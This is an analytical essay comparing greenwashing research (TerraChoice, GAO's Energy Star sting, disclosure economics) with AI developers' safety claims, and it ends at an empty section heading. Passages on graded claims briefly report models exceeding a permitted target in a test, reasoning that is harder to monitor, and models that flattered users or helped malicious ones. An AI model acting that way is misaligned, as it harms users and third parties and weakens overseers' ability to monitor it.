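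The legal experts found that independent certification made claims much clearer, but companies still added slogans of their own. One washing powder had the EU Ecolabel, and its maker published detailed information about the ingredients and packaging, yet the claim under review was that the powder was "gentle on our planet". The expert accepted this as accurate but found it unclear, so it counted as misleading.

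TerraChoice's comparison looks even more favourable to audits. In 2010, more than 30% of products with a Type I ecolabel were free of sins, against 4.4% of all products. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The most common sin that year was the "sin of no proof", found on 70.1% of products. A product committed it if it had neither accessible evidence nor a reliable certificate, so a product with a reliable certificate avoided it by definition. Most of the certified products still committed some other sin.

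The Which? survey has the same weakness in its findings on the word "organic". British producers of organic food must register with an approved body, but no such rule applies to clothing. Of 115 products described as organic, 33 neither displayed a recognised certificate nor gave the percentage of organic material, and most of those were outside food and drink. A certificate was enough to pass, and one of the products that failed, a cotton blazer, may well have been organic. The result does show that many sellers leave out both the certificate and the percentage when the law doesn't require them.

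Audits may also help buyers less than they should, because buyers don't recognise them. In a study for the European Commission (2014), consumers did not distinguish between certified labels and ones that companies had awarded themselves. TerraChoice found fake labels on nearly a third of the products in its 2010 survey, and bought a "certification" mark online for $15. Companies have little reason to pay for a real audit if they can buy the appearance of one so cheaply.

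### The Energy Star test

The history of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, comes closest to a test of auditing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. In the late 2000s, more than 40,000 product models had the label. For most types of product, the label was based on a self-declared claim, because the manufacturer submitted its own energy figures and the government did not verify them.

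The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested this system. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators created four fake manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star certified 15 of them, rejected 2 and had not responded about the other 3 when the investigation ended.

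One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The application went through an automated system, and EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures were plausible. Another was an air cleaner, shown on its manufacturer's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes. Officials queried the figures for a dehumidifier claimed to be 20% more efficient than anything on their list, but approved it after the investigators confirmed the figures by e-mail.

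Energy Star required an independent check for only 4 of the 20 products, and the results for those four were different.

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent check required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent check required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Officials made both rejections after looking beyond the application. The investigators claimed that a designated testing institute had tested their ventilating fan, but when officials asked the institute, it had never seen the fan. Officials rejected a light bulb because it needed certification by an accredited laboratory. They approved only the air cleaner, which was supposed to meet a laboratory's safety standard for ozone. The investigators had left the file number blank, and officials asked them about it instead of asking the laboratory. Four products are too few for a reliable rate, and GAO picked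 them deliberately. Still, the air cleaner's approval suggests that requiring outside verification achieves little if officials take the applicant's word that it has happened.

The test measured how easily a dishonest company could get the label, so the 15 in 20 result can't be used to estimate how many real companies were dishonest or what share of labelled refrigerators wasted electricity. GAO also didn't test the controls that applied once a product was on sale, including checks by competitors. Those controls sometimes worked. After rivals complained, LG Electronics agreed with the Department of Energy on how to test some of its refrigerators, and the department later ordered the company to take the label off several of them.

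Third-party certification began soon afterwards, on 1 January 2011, according to Electronic Design's *Passing the stress test for energy efficiency* (2011). An EPA-recognised laboratory now has to test a product before it can carry the label, and an outside certification body reviews the results. Manufacturers could still use their own unaccredited laboratories if they joined a programme of witnessed or supervised tests, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. ENERGY STAR says that certification bodies also have at least 10% of certified models retested. The EPA publishes lists of the products it disqualifies.

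In 2023 these follow-up tests covered more than 1,200 products and led to 74 disqualifications, which ENERGY STAR's *Products integrity* presents as a compliance rate of 94%. This isn't an unbiased estimate for the market either. According to ENERGY STAR, the EPA can nominate up to half of the products for testing, and the certification bodies choose the rest at random. If 600 of the 1,200 were chosen at random, the failure rate among them could be anywhere from zero, if all 74 failures were nominated products, to about 12%, if none were.

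The difference between GAO's 75% and this 6% doesn't show that the audits worked, because the first is the success rate of deliberate fakes and the second is the failure rate of real products. A better reason to think the reform helped is that a laboratory needs a product to test. GAO's investigators got 15 labels without making a single appliance, which would be much harder now. Energy Star is also unusually easy to audit because the label stands for a measured quantity and a published limit. A laboratory can settle whether a product deserves the label, but it couldn't do the same for a claim as vague as "gentle on our planet".

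### Whether the missing audit is the cause

The surveys support the statement that unaudited environmental claims often mislead. Whether the lack of an audit causes this is a separate question, and the answer affects any prediction about AI developers. If it is the main cause, independent audits of safety claims should remove most of the problem. If sellers exaggerate because vague praise increases sales and buyers can't check it, audits will help only to the extent that they change one of those conditions.

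Certified claims could be better for reasons unrelated to the audit. Companies choose whether to apply for a certificate, and those with good products and careful marketing departments are probably more likely to apply. TerraChoice's figures are compatible with this. In product categories with a long history of green marketing, 28.8% of products had a certificate that TerraChoice recognised and 5.1% were free of sins, compared with 13.8% and 0.3% in newer categories. Certificates may have improved the claims, or experience may have led companies both to seek certificates and to write better claims. TerraChoice credited experience. Neither explanation fits tissue products, since about a quarter or more had a recognised certificate but only one of the 120 was free of sins.

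Of the Commission's 150 claims, 80 were misleading, and 61 of those lacked adequate evidence. An auditor who insisted on evidence would have delayed all 61, although some of the companies may have had evidence they hadn't published. The other 19 had evidence. Seven of them were still inaccurate, which a competent auditor might have noticed. The remaining 12 were accurate and well supported but unclear, and an auditor whose only job was to compare claims with evidence could have passed them all. Better wording would have fixed these 12, and a company can obey ISO 14021's ban on vague claims without hiring an auditor.

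Audits probably do reduce specific claims that are false or unsupported. GAO's test is the best evidence for this, because investigators submitted similar fabrications with and without outside checks, and only the outside checks stopped any. Firmer evidence would require an experiment that randomly assigned some companies to have their claims audited and others not. Researchers in India have come close with pollution audits, but every factory in their experiment had an auditor, and they varied only how the auditors were chosen and paid.

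## Why sellers overstate what buyers cannot check, and whether AI fits

The surveys of green claims can't show why so many of them mislead. Economists have an explanation that would apply to any product, green or not. It has four steps:

1. Buyers cannot check the quality that a seller claims.
2. The claim brings the seller more sales, more investment or lighter regulation.
3. The penalty that the seller can expect for overstating is smaller than this gain.
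4. Sellers therefore overstate, mostly in ways that are hard to disprove.

If AI developers are in the same position as companies that make green claims, the record of those claims is a reasonable guide to how developers will describe the safety of their models. The two groups' positions are similar in some respects but not in others.

### Qualities that buyers cannot see

Economists sort products by when the buyer finds out how good they are. A shopper can judge clothes by inspecting them in the shop and wine by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. Dolphin-safe tuna is a credence good because it tastes the same however the crew caught it.

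*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains why buyers' other ways of protecting themselves often fail. Experience helps only if the buyer can trace a bad result to the product. A driver whose brakes wear out early may not know whether the car was at fault. Manufacturers give warranties on televisions, but hospitals almost never give them on treatment, because patients struggle to judge its quality even afterwards. A brand can reflect the experience of many buyers, but this helps little if none of them could judge the quality either.

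Baksi and Bose (2007), in *Credence Goods, Efficient Labelling Policies, and Regulatory Enforcement*, model a market in which "green" products cost more to make than "brown" ones and buyers can't tell them apart. Without labels that buyers can believe, only brown products remain, and prices can't fix this. Nobody would make green products if they sold for the same price as brown ones, and if they sold for more, every brown producer would call its product green.

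Many of an AI model's safety properties are credence qualities. A programmer soon learns whether a model writes good code, but could use it daily for a year without learning whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares AI models with aviation software, whose safety consumers can't evaluate directly either. If buyers can't assess a system's risk, they can't offer less for a riskier one. They could wait to see which systems fail, but some failures might be catastrophic or irreversible.

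Other safety properties are easier to check. Users can notice when a model invents facts about a subject they know well, or deletes files it should have left alone. The claim that buyers cannot check safety is therefore most accurate for rare events, misuse by other people and anything the developer did before release, and much less accurate for everyday faults.

### How much a claim tells a buyer

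Suppose that half of the products on a market are safe. Every safe seller claims safety, and so do 80% of unsafe sellers. Out of 100 products, 50 are safe and carry the claim, 40 are unsafe and carry it, and 10 are unsafe and don't. A buyer who sees the claim can work out the chance that the product is safe:

50 ÷ (50 + 40) ≈ 56%

The claim raises the buyer's estimate from 50% by less than six percentage points. The size of the increase depends on how many unsafe sellers make the claim.

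| Unsafe sellers who claim safety | Chance that a product with the claim is safe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Unsafe sellers benefit from making the claim even though it tells buyers little. All ten products without the claim are unsafe, so a buyer who understood this market would have no confidence in a seller who stayed silent. Adding the claim raises that buyer's confidence from zero to about 56%. The ten silent sellers therefore have an incentive to make the claim too, and once they do, buyers learn nothing from it.

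Safe sellers lose from this. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew to be safe and nothing for an unsafe one. If they were 56% confident that any product with the claim was safe, they would pay about $56 for it. A seller that spent $20 per unit on safety would get the same price as one that spent nothing, so it might reasonably stop spending the $20.

Real buyers rarely do this arithmetic. Some take claims at face value, which makes false claims more profitable than in the example, while others ignore all such claims, which makes false claims less profitable. With AI, the calculation is most useful for general statements. If every leading developer announces that it takes safety seriously, the announcement can't help a buyer choose between them.

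### What a seller gains

Some buyers will pay extra for a quality they can't see. Baksi and Bose cite Danish data from 1997 to 2001, in which shoppers were willing to pay 13–18% more for toilet paper with the Nordic Swan, a certified ecolabel. A self-declared claim probably earns a smaller premium, but it costs almost nothing to print.

Investors add to the pressure. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) reports that professionally managed American assets using socially responsible investment strategies grew from $639 billion in 1995 to $3.07 trillion at the start of 2010. Companies also copy their rivals. The bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that its public commitments lagged behind those of its competitors.

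A good reputation may also help a company argue against regulation. Delmas and Burbano describe how General Electric advertised its environmental work in its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air requirements. They don't show that the campaign helped the lobbying, but a company that seems to be solving a problem voluntarily can argue that regulation is unnecessary.

AI developers sell to cautious customers, raise money from investors and try to influence legislators, so safety claims could help them with all three. How much they help is hard to say. *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes how a shoe company's share price rose by 600% after it vaguely announced a move into AI. Investors can evidently reward an unchecked statement about AI, but this one had nothing to do with safety. Buyers may care far more about what a model can do. Still,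 developers choose what goes into a launch post, and they probably wouldn't give safety so much space if they expected nothing in return.

### What a seller risks

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company that weighs this gain against the risk of exposure. The paper defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record, all of it true, while withholding the bad news. One of its examples is Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed the system on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones sailing in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

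The company in the model has two activities, and each may turn out well or badly for the environment. Its manager may or may not learn each result before reporting to investors, and can hide a result but can't invent one. If the company reports one success and doesn't mention its other activity, an activist investigates. The activist sometimes finds a hidden failure and punishes the company, for instance by starting a boycott. Lyon and Maxwell compare the expected penalty with the most that the company could gain:

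η = αP ÷ (u − d)

Here α is the chance that the activist catches and punishes the company, P is the penalty, u is the value of a success and d is the value of a failure. A company with one success and one known failure always hides the failure when η is zero, and never reports the success alone when η is 1 or more.

Some invented numbers show why investors' scepticism isn't enough to stop this. Let a success be worth $10 million and a failure nothing. Each activity has an even chance of success, and the manager has an even chance of knowing each result. A company with one success and one failure is worth $10 million if it reports both. If it reports only the success, investors can't distinguish it from a company that doesn't yet know its second result. Such honest companies are twice as common in this example, and are worth $15 million on average, so investors arrive at:

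(2 × $15m + 1 × $10m) ÷ 3 ≈ $13.3m

The company gains about $3.3 million by hiding the failure, even though investors expect companies to hide failures. If the activist catches one such company in ten, the punishment would have to cost more than $33 million to outweigh the gain. Even that wouldn't end the practice, because as fewer companies hid failures, investors would trust a report of a single success more, and the gain from hiding a failure would rise towards $5 million. The punishment would then need to be $50 million, or five times the value of a success.

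Delmas and Burbano call lax and uncertain regulation a key driver of greenwashing. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, brought 37 environmental cases from 1990 to 2000 and then none until 2009. Activists and journalists can damage a company's reputation, but they think exposure would deter far more companies if it had legal consequences.

Dhanorkar makes the same argument about "AI washing", meaning overselling the benefits of AI while glossing over its risks. He thinks the expected gain from doing this far exceeds the expected penalty. He doesn't estimate either, so this is a plausible judgement rather than a finding. It also covers much more than safety claims. For safety claims, the chance of punishment may also be low because the developer holds most of the evidence, and by the time outsiders have disproved a claim about one model, the developer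 may already be selling the next.

### When silence counts as bad news

An older line of theory predicts the opposite, that companies will disclose everything without any audit or law. Suppose five developers have each run the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Buyers know that each developer has a score, and nobody can fake one. The developer with 5 publishes it. Buyers now expect the silent developers to average 2.5, so the one with 4 publishes as well. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. The developer with 2 publishes for the same reason, and buyers can infer that the one still silent scored 1.

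Economists call this process unravelling. Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence from healthcare, education and finance and concluded that it often doesn't happen. If it happened reliably, safetywashing by omission couldn't last, because good developers would publish everything and buyers would assume the worst about those that didn't.

In the simplest case, sellers withhold information because disclosing it is expensive. They may also withhold it when buyers don't know what the seller knows. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a manager who hides a failure can pass for one who is still waiting for the result. As the chance that the manager knows every result approaches certainty, companies with mixed records go back to disclosing everything.

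A good company sometimes prefers not to disclose how good its product is. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that this can happen even when disclosure costs nothing, if the product has several qualities and buyers disagree about which ones they want. Bonroy and Constantatos, in *On the use of labels in credence goods markets*, find that a fully informative label can make two rival firms compete harder and reduce both firms' profits, so the better firm may not want the label.

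Unravelling also requires buyers to notice when information is missing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how buyers choose AI systems whose quality they can't see, cites research on nutrition labels. When labelling was voluntary, makers of healthy food used the labels, but makers of unhealthy food often didn't. Mandatory labels changed what people bought, so shoppers can hardly have already assumed the worst about unlabelled food.

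The conditions for unravelling are mostly absent in AI. Developers can choose from many safety tests, so if a system card has no score for one of them, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld a bad result or never ran the test. The theory also covers only verifiable facts, so it doesn't apply to a phrase like "our most aligned model".

A safety framework can restore some of the pressure to disclose. If a developer has promised to test every major model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, a system card without that result looks suspicious. Lyon and Maxwell argue similarly that when outsiders know a company has an environmental management system such as ISO 14001, they know it measures its effects and are more suspicious when it reports nothing. But companies may prefer not to measure. Lyon and Maxwell cite research finding that many American firms decided against ISO 14001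 to limit public access to internal information. A developer could avoid an awkward test for the same reason.

### Why overstatement seldom takes the form of a lie

A seller risks more by printing a false number than by printing a vague word or a true but unrepresentative number. If sellers respond to that risk, false claims should be rare, and vague or unrepresentative ones common. TerraChoice found roughly this pattern in 2007, when it judged less than 1% of claims to be false but faulted nearly every product for something else.

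Pressure to be open can lead firms to make selective claims. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) reports that some firms respond to demands for environmental reports by disclosing their relatively harmless effects, which makes them look transparent while hiding their real performance. Lyon and Maxwell describe a voluntary American government programme in which electricity companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases from individual projects without reporting their total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas companies outside the programme reduced theirs.

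People can also overstate without meaning to. Delmas and Burbano suggest that marketing departments sometimes exaggerate because they haven't talked to the people who developed the product. Managers with publicity targets may check a claim less carefully or ignore their doubts about it. Optimism also contributes. In one survey, 80% of new entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, and a third put it at 100%, but on average they gave a business like theirs only 59%.

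These explanations seem at least as likely for AI as for detergent. A team that has spent months making a model safer will find it hard to judge the result impartially, and the person who writes the launch post may not have read the whole system card. Even if AI developers are honest, their claims will tend to be overstated if errors in the company's favour go uncorrected more often than errors against it, which is likely when nobody outside checks.

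### How AI developers differ from other sellers

A supermarket sells hundreds of products with green claims, and few people examine any of them closely. Only a handful of companies make the leading AI models, and researchers, journalists and rivals study every release. Where outsiders can test a claim, this scrutiny makes an overstatement more likely to be exposed, which weakens the prediction that companies will overstate. But although Delmas and Burbano expect large, well-known firms to attract more scrutiny, they also expect the more profitable ones to survive fines and bad publicity more easily.

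Criticism can also make companies disclose less. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, more scrutiny always reduces greenwash, but some companies "clam up" instead of disclosing everything. People already expect these companies to do well, and the companies don't fully know their own results. They gain little by announcing one more success and lose a lot by admitting a failure. Companies with poor reputations are more likely to start disclosing everything. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, major oil companies on average doubled the space given to environmental issues in their annual reports. If the same holds for AI, critics will make developers more honest in the results they publish, but the developers with the best reputations for safety may publish fewer results.

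**Large customers can run their own tests.** A bank can try a model on thousands of its own documents before signing a contract, while a shopper can't test a detergent for its effect on rivers. Business customers can also negotiate with the model's provider, which is how *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models them. Testing and bargaining weaken the prediction that sellers will overstate safety when the faults would hurt the customer. If the bank and the public use the same model, the public benefits from the bank's tests too.

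This protection is limited. A bank has little reason to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and it can't observe how the developer tested the model before release. It may also not share its findings. Dranove and Jin note that information about quality is often worth collecting only if many buyers share it, so customers who test separately will skip some tests that would be worthwhile if they shared the results.

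**Staff and investors also read the claims.** Investors make overstatement more likely. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the manager hides failures to raise the company's share price, perhaps because a bonus depends on it. Some staff know whether a claim is true and can object or talk to a journalist, which makes an outright lie dangerous. But a developer that wants to hire people who care about safety has another reason to make itself look safe. Staff are also less likely to risk their jobs over a flattering choice of baseline than over a fabricated result, so they probably reduce lying but do little to prevent selective claims.

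Many AI safety claims are promises. A promise to hold back a dangerous model can't be false on the day the developer makes it. Lyon and Maxwell's model doesn't cover promises because the company in it can publish only verifiable facts. Delmas and Burbano better explain why promises go unkept. A manager announces a plan, intending to pay for it later. When the time comes, the cost is immediate and the benefit still distant, so the manager puts it off. Large organisations also change slowly. Reporters criticised Bob Dudley, who took over the oil company BP after the Macondo well explosion, for doing little about safety except talking about it. Delmas and Burbano think he may have meant what he said but found the company slow to change.

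The prediction that sellers overstate what buyers cannot check is stronger for promises, though the overstatement takes longer to emerge and may appear as a quietly rewritten policy. Unlike praise, a promise with a date or a clear threshold gives outsiders something definite to check later. Several developers did hold back models in 2026.

**"Safe" has no agreed measure.** This considerably strengthens the prediction because it undermines the best argument for letting sellers label their own products. Baksi and Bose find that self-labelling is usually better for society than third-party labelling, as long as the government inspects some sellers at random and fines those who cheat. Certification costs money and can raise the price of green products, and a higher price makes faking the label more tempting. In their numerical example, a false label is worth about 6.3 units of profit and the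 fine is 50. By their formula, the government has to inspect only about 11% of the firms that call themselves green to deter all cheating. When they raise the cost of an inspection from 5 units to 55, certifying green products becomes slightly better than self-labelling.

The inspector in this model can always tell green from brown, but no inspector can tell whether an AI system is safe until someone defines "safe". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses an abstract notion of safety and notes that real deployments require measures and test procedures. Environmental regulators have had this trouble with much simpler words. Delmas and Burbano describe how the FTC charged the retailer Kmart in 2009 with falsely calling its disposable plates biodegradable, because most of them, like Lee and Uehara's rubbish bags, would end up in landfills or incinerators. The FTC conceded that by that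 standard even a piece of fruit or a vegetable might not qualify as biodegradable.

However, buyers who realise that "safe" could mean anything may ignore the word, which slightly reduces what the seller gains from using it. Buyers have less reason to ignore narrow claims, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a named test.

**Harm may fall on people who bought nothing.** If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never used the model. They can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product, and the developer's other customers have little reason to check its safety claims on their behalf. Lyon and Maxwell distinguish greenwash from ordinary misleading advertising by such effects on outsiders. This makes AI more like the environmental case and strengthens the prediction.

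AI safety claims may also have a different audience from environmental claims. Some shoppers pay extra to protect dolphins, but a company choosing software may not do the same for strangers. In that case, claims about catastrophic risk would win developers few sales and would mainly serve to reassure governments and the public. Regulators can demand evidence that shoppers can't, so developers might take more care over these claims than over their advertising slogans.

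### Six predictions

If the argument applies to AI, developers' published claims should show the following patterns.

1. **Vague praise.** Developers will call models "safe", "responsible" or "aligned" without naming the property they measured, because nobody can disprove such words. The prediction fails if most uses of these words come with a specific property and a result.
2. **Missing evidence.** For many safety claims, outsiders will find no evidence that they could check. The gaps should be largest for claims about what the developer did before release, since only its own records can confirm them.
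3. **Chosen tests and baselines.** Developers will favour tests on which a model does well and comparisons that flatter it. If so, tests that disappear from one system card to the next should tend to give worse results when outsiders run them on the new model.
4. **Implied endorsement.** Buyers who can't check a claim look for someone who has. Developers will therefore mention outside testers, institutes and certificates in ways that suggest more approval than those bodies gave.
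5. **Claims left standing after the facts change.** A correction costs the developer something and earns it little. Old claims will stay in place after a model, a policy or the evidence changes, unless a critic draws attention to them.
6. **Worse behaviour as competition grows.** Overstatement should increase when rival models are close in quality and developers hurry to release them, because the gain from a small advantage is larger and there is less time to check. This is the least certain of the six. Rivals also have the skill and the motive to expose each other's claims, as LG's competitors did over its refrigerators, so competition could improve the claims that a rival can test and worsen the rest.

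## Vague and unsupported safety claims by AI developers

If AI developers behave like sellers of green products, we would expect their safety claims to often be vague, lack evidence that outsiders can check, and stay in place after the facts have changed. We would also expect competition to make these problems worse. A few individual claims give a first impression of whether this is happening, and researchers have measured more systematically what developers publish about safety and how their promises change.

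### Eight claims graded by ISO's rules

The eight claims in the table date from 2025 and 2026 and come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. None comes from xAI or a Chinese developer. The claims are not a random sample. Researchers or journalists had already quoted most of them, in some cases to object to them, so faults are probably more common here than in developers' claims generally.

The first grade applies ISO's ban on vague wording. The second measures whether an outsider could check the claim without confidential information. The third measures whether the claim refers to a particular model, date or event, so that a reader can tell when it is out of date. ISO goes further and requires companies to reassess their claims.

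| Claim | Specific | Open to checking | Datable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra is "our most aligned model" | No | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI: Astra never went beyond its permitted target in a test where Sol did so in 48.2% of cases | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI: it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses before releasing Sol | Partly | No | Yes |
| Google: it is "constantly testing to ensure mitigations are working as intended" | No | No | No |
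| Google DeepMind: it "sharpened" the capability levels in its safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: the possible use of its AI in a military strike "doesn't even violate our red lines" | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: a list of changes across four versions of its compliance framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta: training its model caused "0 tons" of greenhouse gas emissions, after counting clean energy | Yes | Partly | Yes |

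Google's claim about constant testing is the weakest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, quotes it from a description of how Google releases models. The description begins "As appropriate", and the process it describes "may" start with internal testing, so Google could skip that step without making the description false. Google also published no results showing how well the mitigations worked in its flagship model, Gemini 2.5.

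Outsiders can fully check only Google DeepMind's claim, because both versions of its framework are public. Zhu (2026) reports in *Silent Revision* that the wording of one capability level, for AI that speeds up AI research, changed from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from ...". Removing the number and the baseline years made this level less sharp. DeepMind may have been referring to other parts of the framework, since Zhu found that the same revision strengthened seven commitments, though it weakened or removed 17.

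Anthropic's list of changes is specific, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document, so outsiders can't check the list against them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the claim about red lines when asked about the company's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use was within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. He may have been right, but he couldn't substantiate the claim without knowing how the system had been used.

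Meta's claim about emissions from training its model is environmental, so ISO 14021 covers it. Meta published two estimates of the greenhouse gases released, 1,999 tons based on where it used the electricity and zero after counting its purchases of clean energy. The 2026 edition of the standard treats "net zero", which Meta also claimed for its operations, as unsuitable for self-declaration. Meta gave more support for its emissions claim than for its safeguards. In the transparency index, it earned none of the five points for publishing information about the mitigations built into its model.

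The sample is too small to show how common vague praise is. OpenAI's slogan about Astra is as vague as "eco" on a bottle, but OpenAI also published a system card with specific results.

### Whether anyone can call a model safe or aligned

ISO 14021 bars claims of sustainability because nobody can measure it. The same reasoning would also rule out an unqualified claim that a model is safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that the trustworthiness of general-purpose AI can only be tested imperfectly and never guaranteed. In their view, practices such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, have made safety claims acceptable without providing that guarantee.

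People call cars and toys safe without meaning that they can never hurt anyone, but a toy manufacturer can point to a published standard with limits and test methods. AI developers have little comparable to cite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power, and no standardised external audits exist.

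Another problem with "aligned" is that it can describe a dangerous model. If the word means that a model does what its users intend, an aligned model will help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute made this point about past harms, including cyberattacks and the suicides of chatbot users. The reviewer thought alignment was arguably working "too well" in these cases, because the models flattered users or complied with malicious ones. Developers usually mean something broader by "aligned", so they need to define it.

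A comparison is easier to defend than an absolute claim, because a developer can say that one model is better aligned than another without a complete measure of alignment if it does better on every relevant test. OpenAI's results for Astra were mixed, though. It had fewer flags for misbehaviour than Sol, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. Whether that difficulty counts against Astra's alignment depends on the definition of alignment, which the slogan doesn't include. OpenAI could have led with the result about permitted targets, which includes a named test, a baseline and two numbers. A single test can make a model look better than it is, but readers would at least know what OpenAI had measured.

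### Evidence behind the claims

The transparency index is the broadest measure of missing evidence. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company publishes the results of risk tests when it releases a model. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a chance to correct their scores.

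The 13 companies published much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Eight listed the mitigations they had built into the model and three published results on how well these worked, but none published what an outsider would need to repeat those tests. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

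Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for the imbalance. Good capability results attract customers, while results about risks could increase a company's liability if somebody is harmed. Similar incentives lead to greenwashing.

ISO 14021 bans claims that depend on confidential evidence. None of the eight companies published enough for an outsider to repeat its tests of mitigations. If the ban applied to AI, some companies might still be able to keep claims about safeguards in public models, because an outsider might be able to devise a new test for them. Claims about training data or internal monitoring would probably have to be withdrawn.

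Other reviews reached similar conclusions. In the 100 model cards covered by *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories of information appear in more than 90% of cards, while safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half. The review counts topics, so even one uninformative sentence may have raised a card's total. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their own risk management. Few of them disclosed their full methods or systematically checked that their practices matched the controls they described.

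The prediction that evidence would be missing holds up well, but the more detailed prediction that the gaps would be largest for claims about what a developer did before release does not. Five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, which is a fact about process. Three published results on their mitigations, which are part of the product. These are only two indicators, but they give no sign that process claims are worse documented.

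The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages are hard to compare because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators, made several stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Stricter indicators could easily explain Google's 6-point fall and Anthropic's 5-point fall, but they seem less likely to explain all of Meta's 29-point fall.

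AI developers can publish evidence for their claims if they want to. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, along with a model card detailing how it had evaluated the tool. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a few opaque classifiers whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish such details. Secrecy seems easy to justify in child-safety technology, since offenders might learn how to avoid detection, but OpenAI still found something useful to publish.

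More disclosure would not necessarily mean more safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that companies can safetywash by reporting measurements that do little to make a model safer. IBM's score of 95 in the transparency index is evidence that it published a great deal, but the score does not directly measure whether its models are safe.

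### Missing documents and false claims

Google's Gemini 2.5 is a case of missing evidence, which is not the same as a false claim. When Google released the model in 2025, it did not meet the index's standard of testing for risks before release and reporting the results at release. Google's description of its staged releases suggests how this can happen. It may first open a model to trusted testers, then to some users and then to everyone, so the company and its critics can disagree about when the model was released and when its safety document was due.

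Wan and colleagues gave xAI no points for information about Grok 3's risks or built-in mitigations. xAI and Google both did better with later models. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that the document for Grok 4.1 covers refusals, dangerous uses and resistance to attack, and that the one for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on safety evaluation.

Other developers have never published a safety framework. As of mid-2026, these included DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China, and Mistral in France, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers complained that Z.ai leaves catastrophic risk entirely to government guidance. A developer with no framework can't be accused of weakening one, so judging developers only by their broken promises would favour those that promise least.

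Companies sometimes disclose missing evidence when asked. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration, among other commitments, that they would protect their models from theft. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some of them because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies are not the same, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but they suggest that some companies had protections in 2024 that they hadn't described. Companies' corrections and new disclosures during the 2025 index raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

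Clearly false claims are much rarer in this record than missing documents. Of the eight claims in the table, only DeepMind's "sharpened" comes close to being clearly false, and only for one threshold. This resembles TerraChoice's finding that sellers of green products rarely print outright lies. But the evidence that AI developers are honest is weak, because outsiders can't tell a false claim about a secret test from a true one. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

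Candour can also make a company look worse than its rivals. In its answers to the institute's questionnaire, OpenAI indicated that outside testing was complete only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. This reflects badly on OpenAI because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company too. No other company disclosed when its outside tests took place relative to its internal use of the model, so readers could criticise only OpenAI on this point.

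### Promises that developers rewrote

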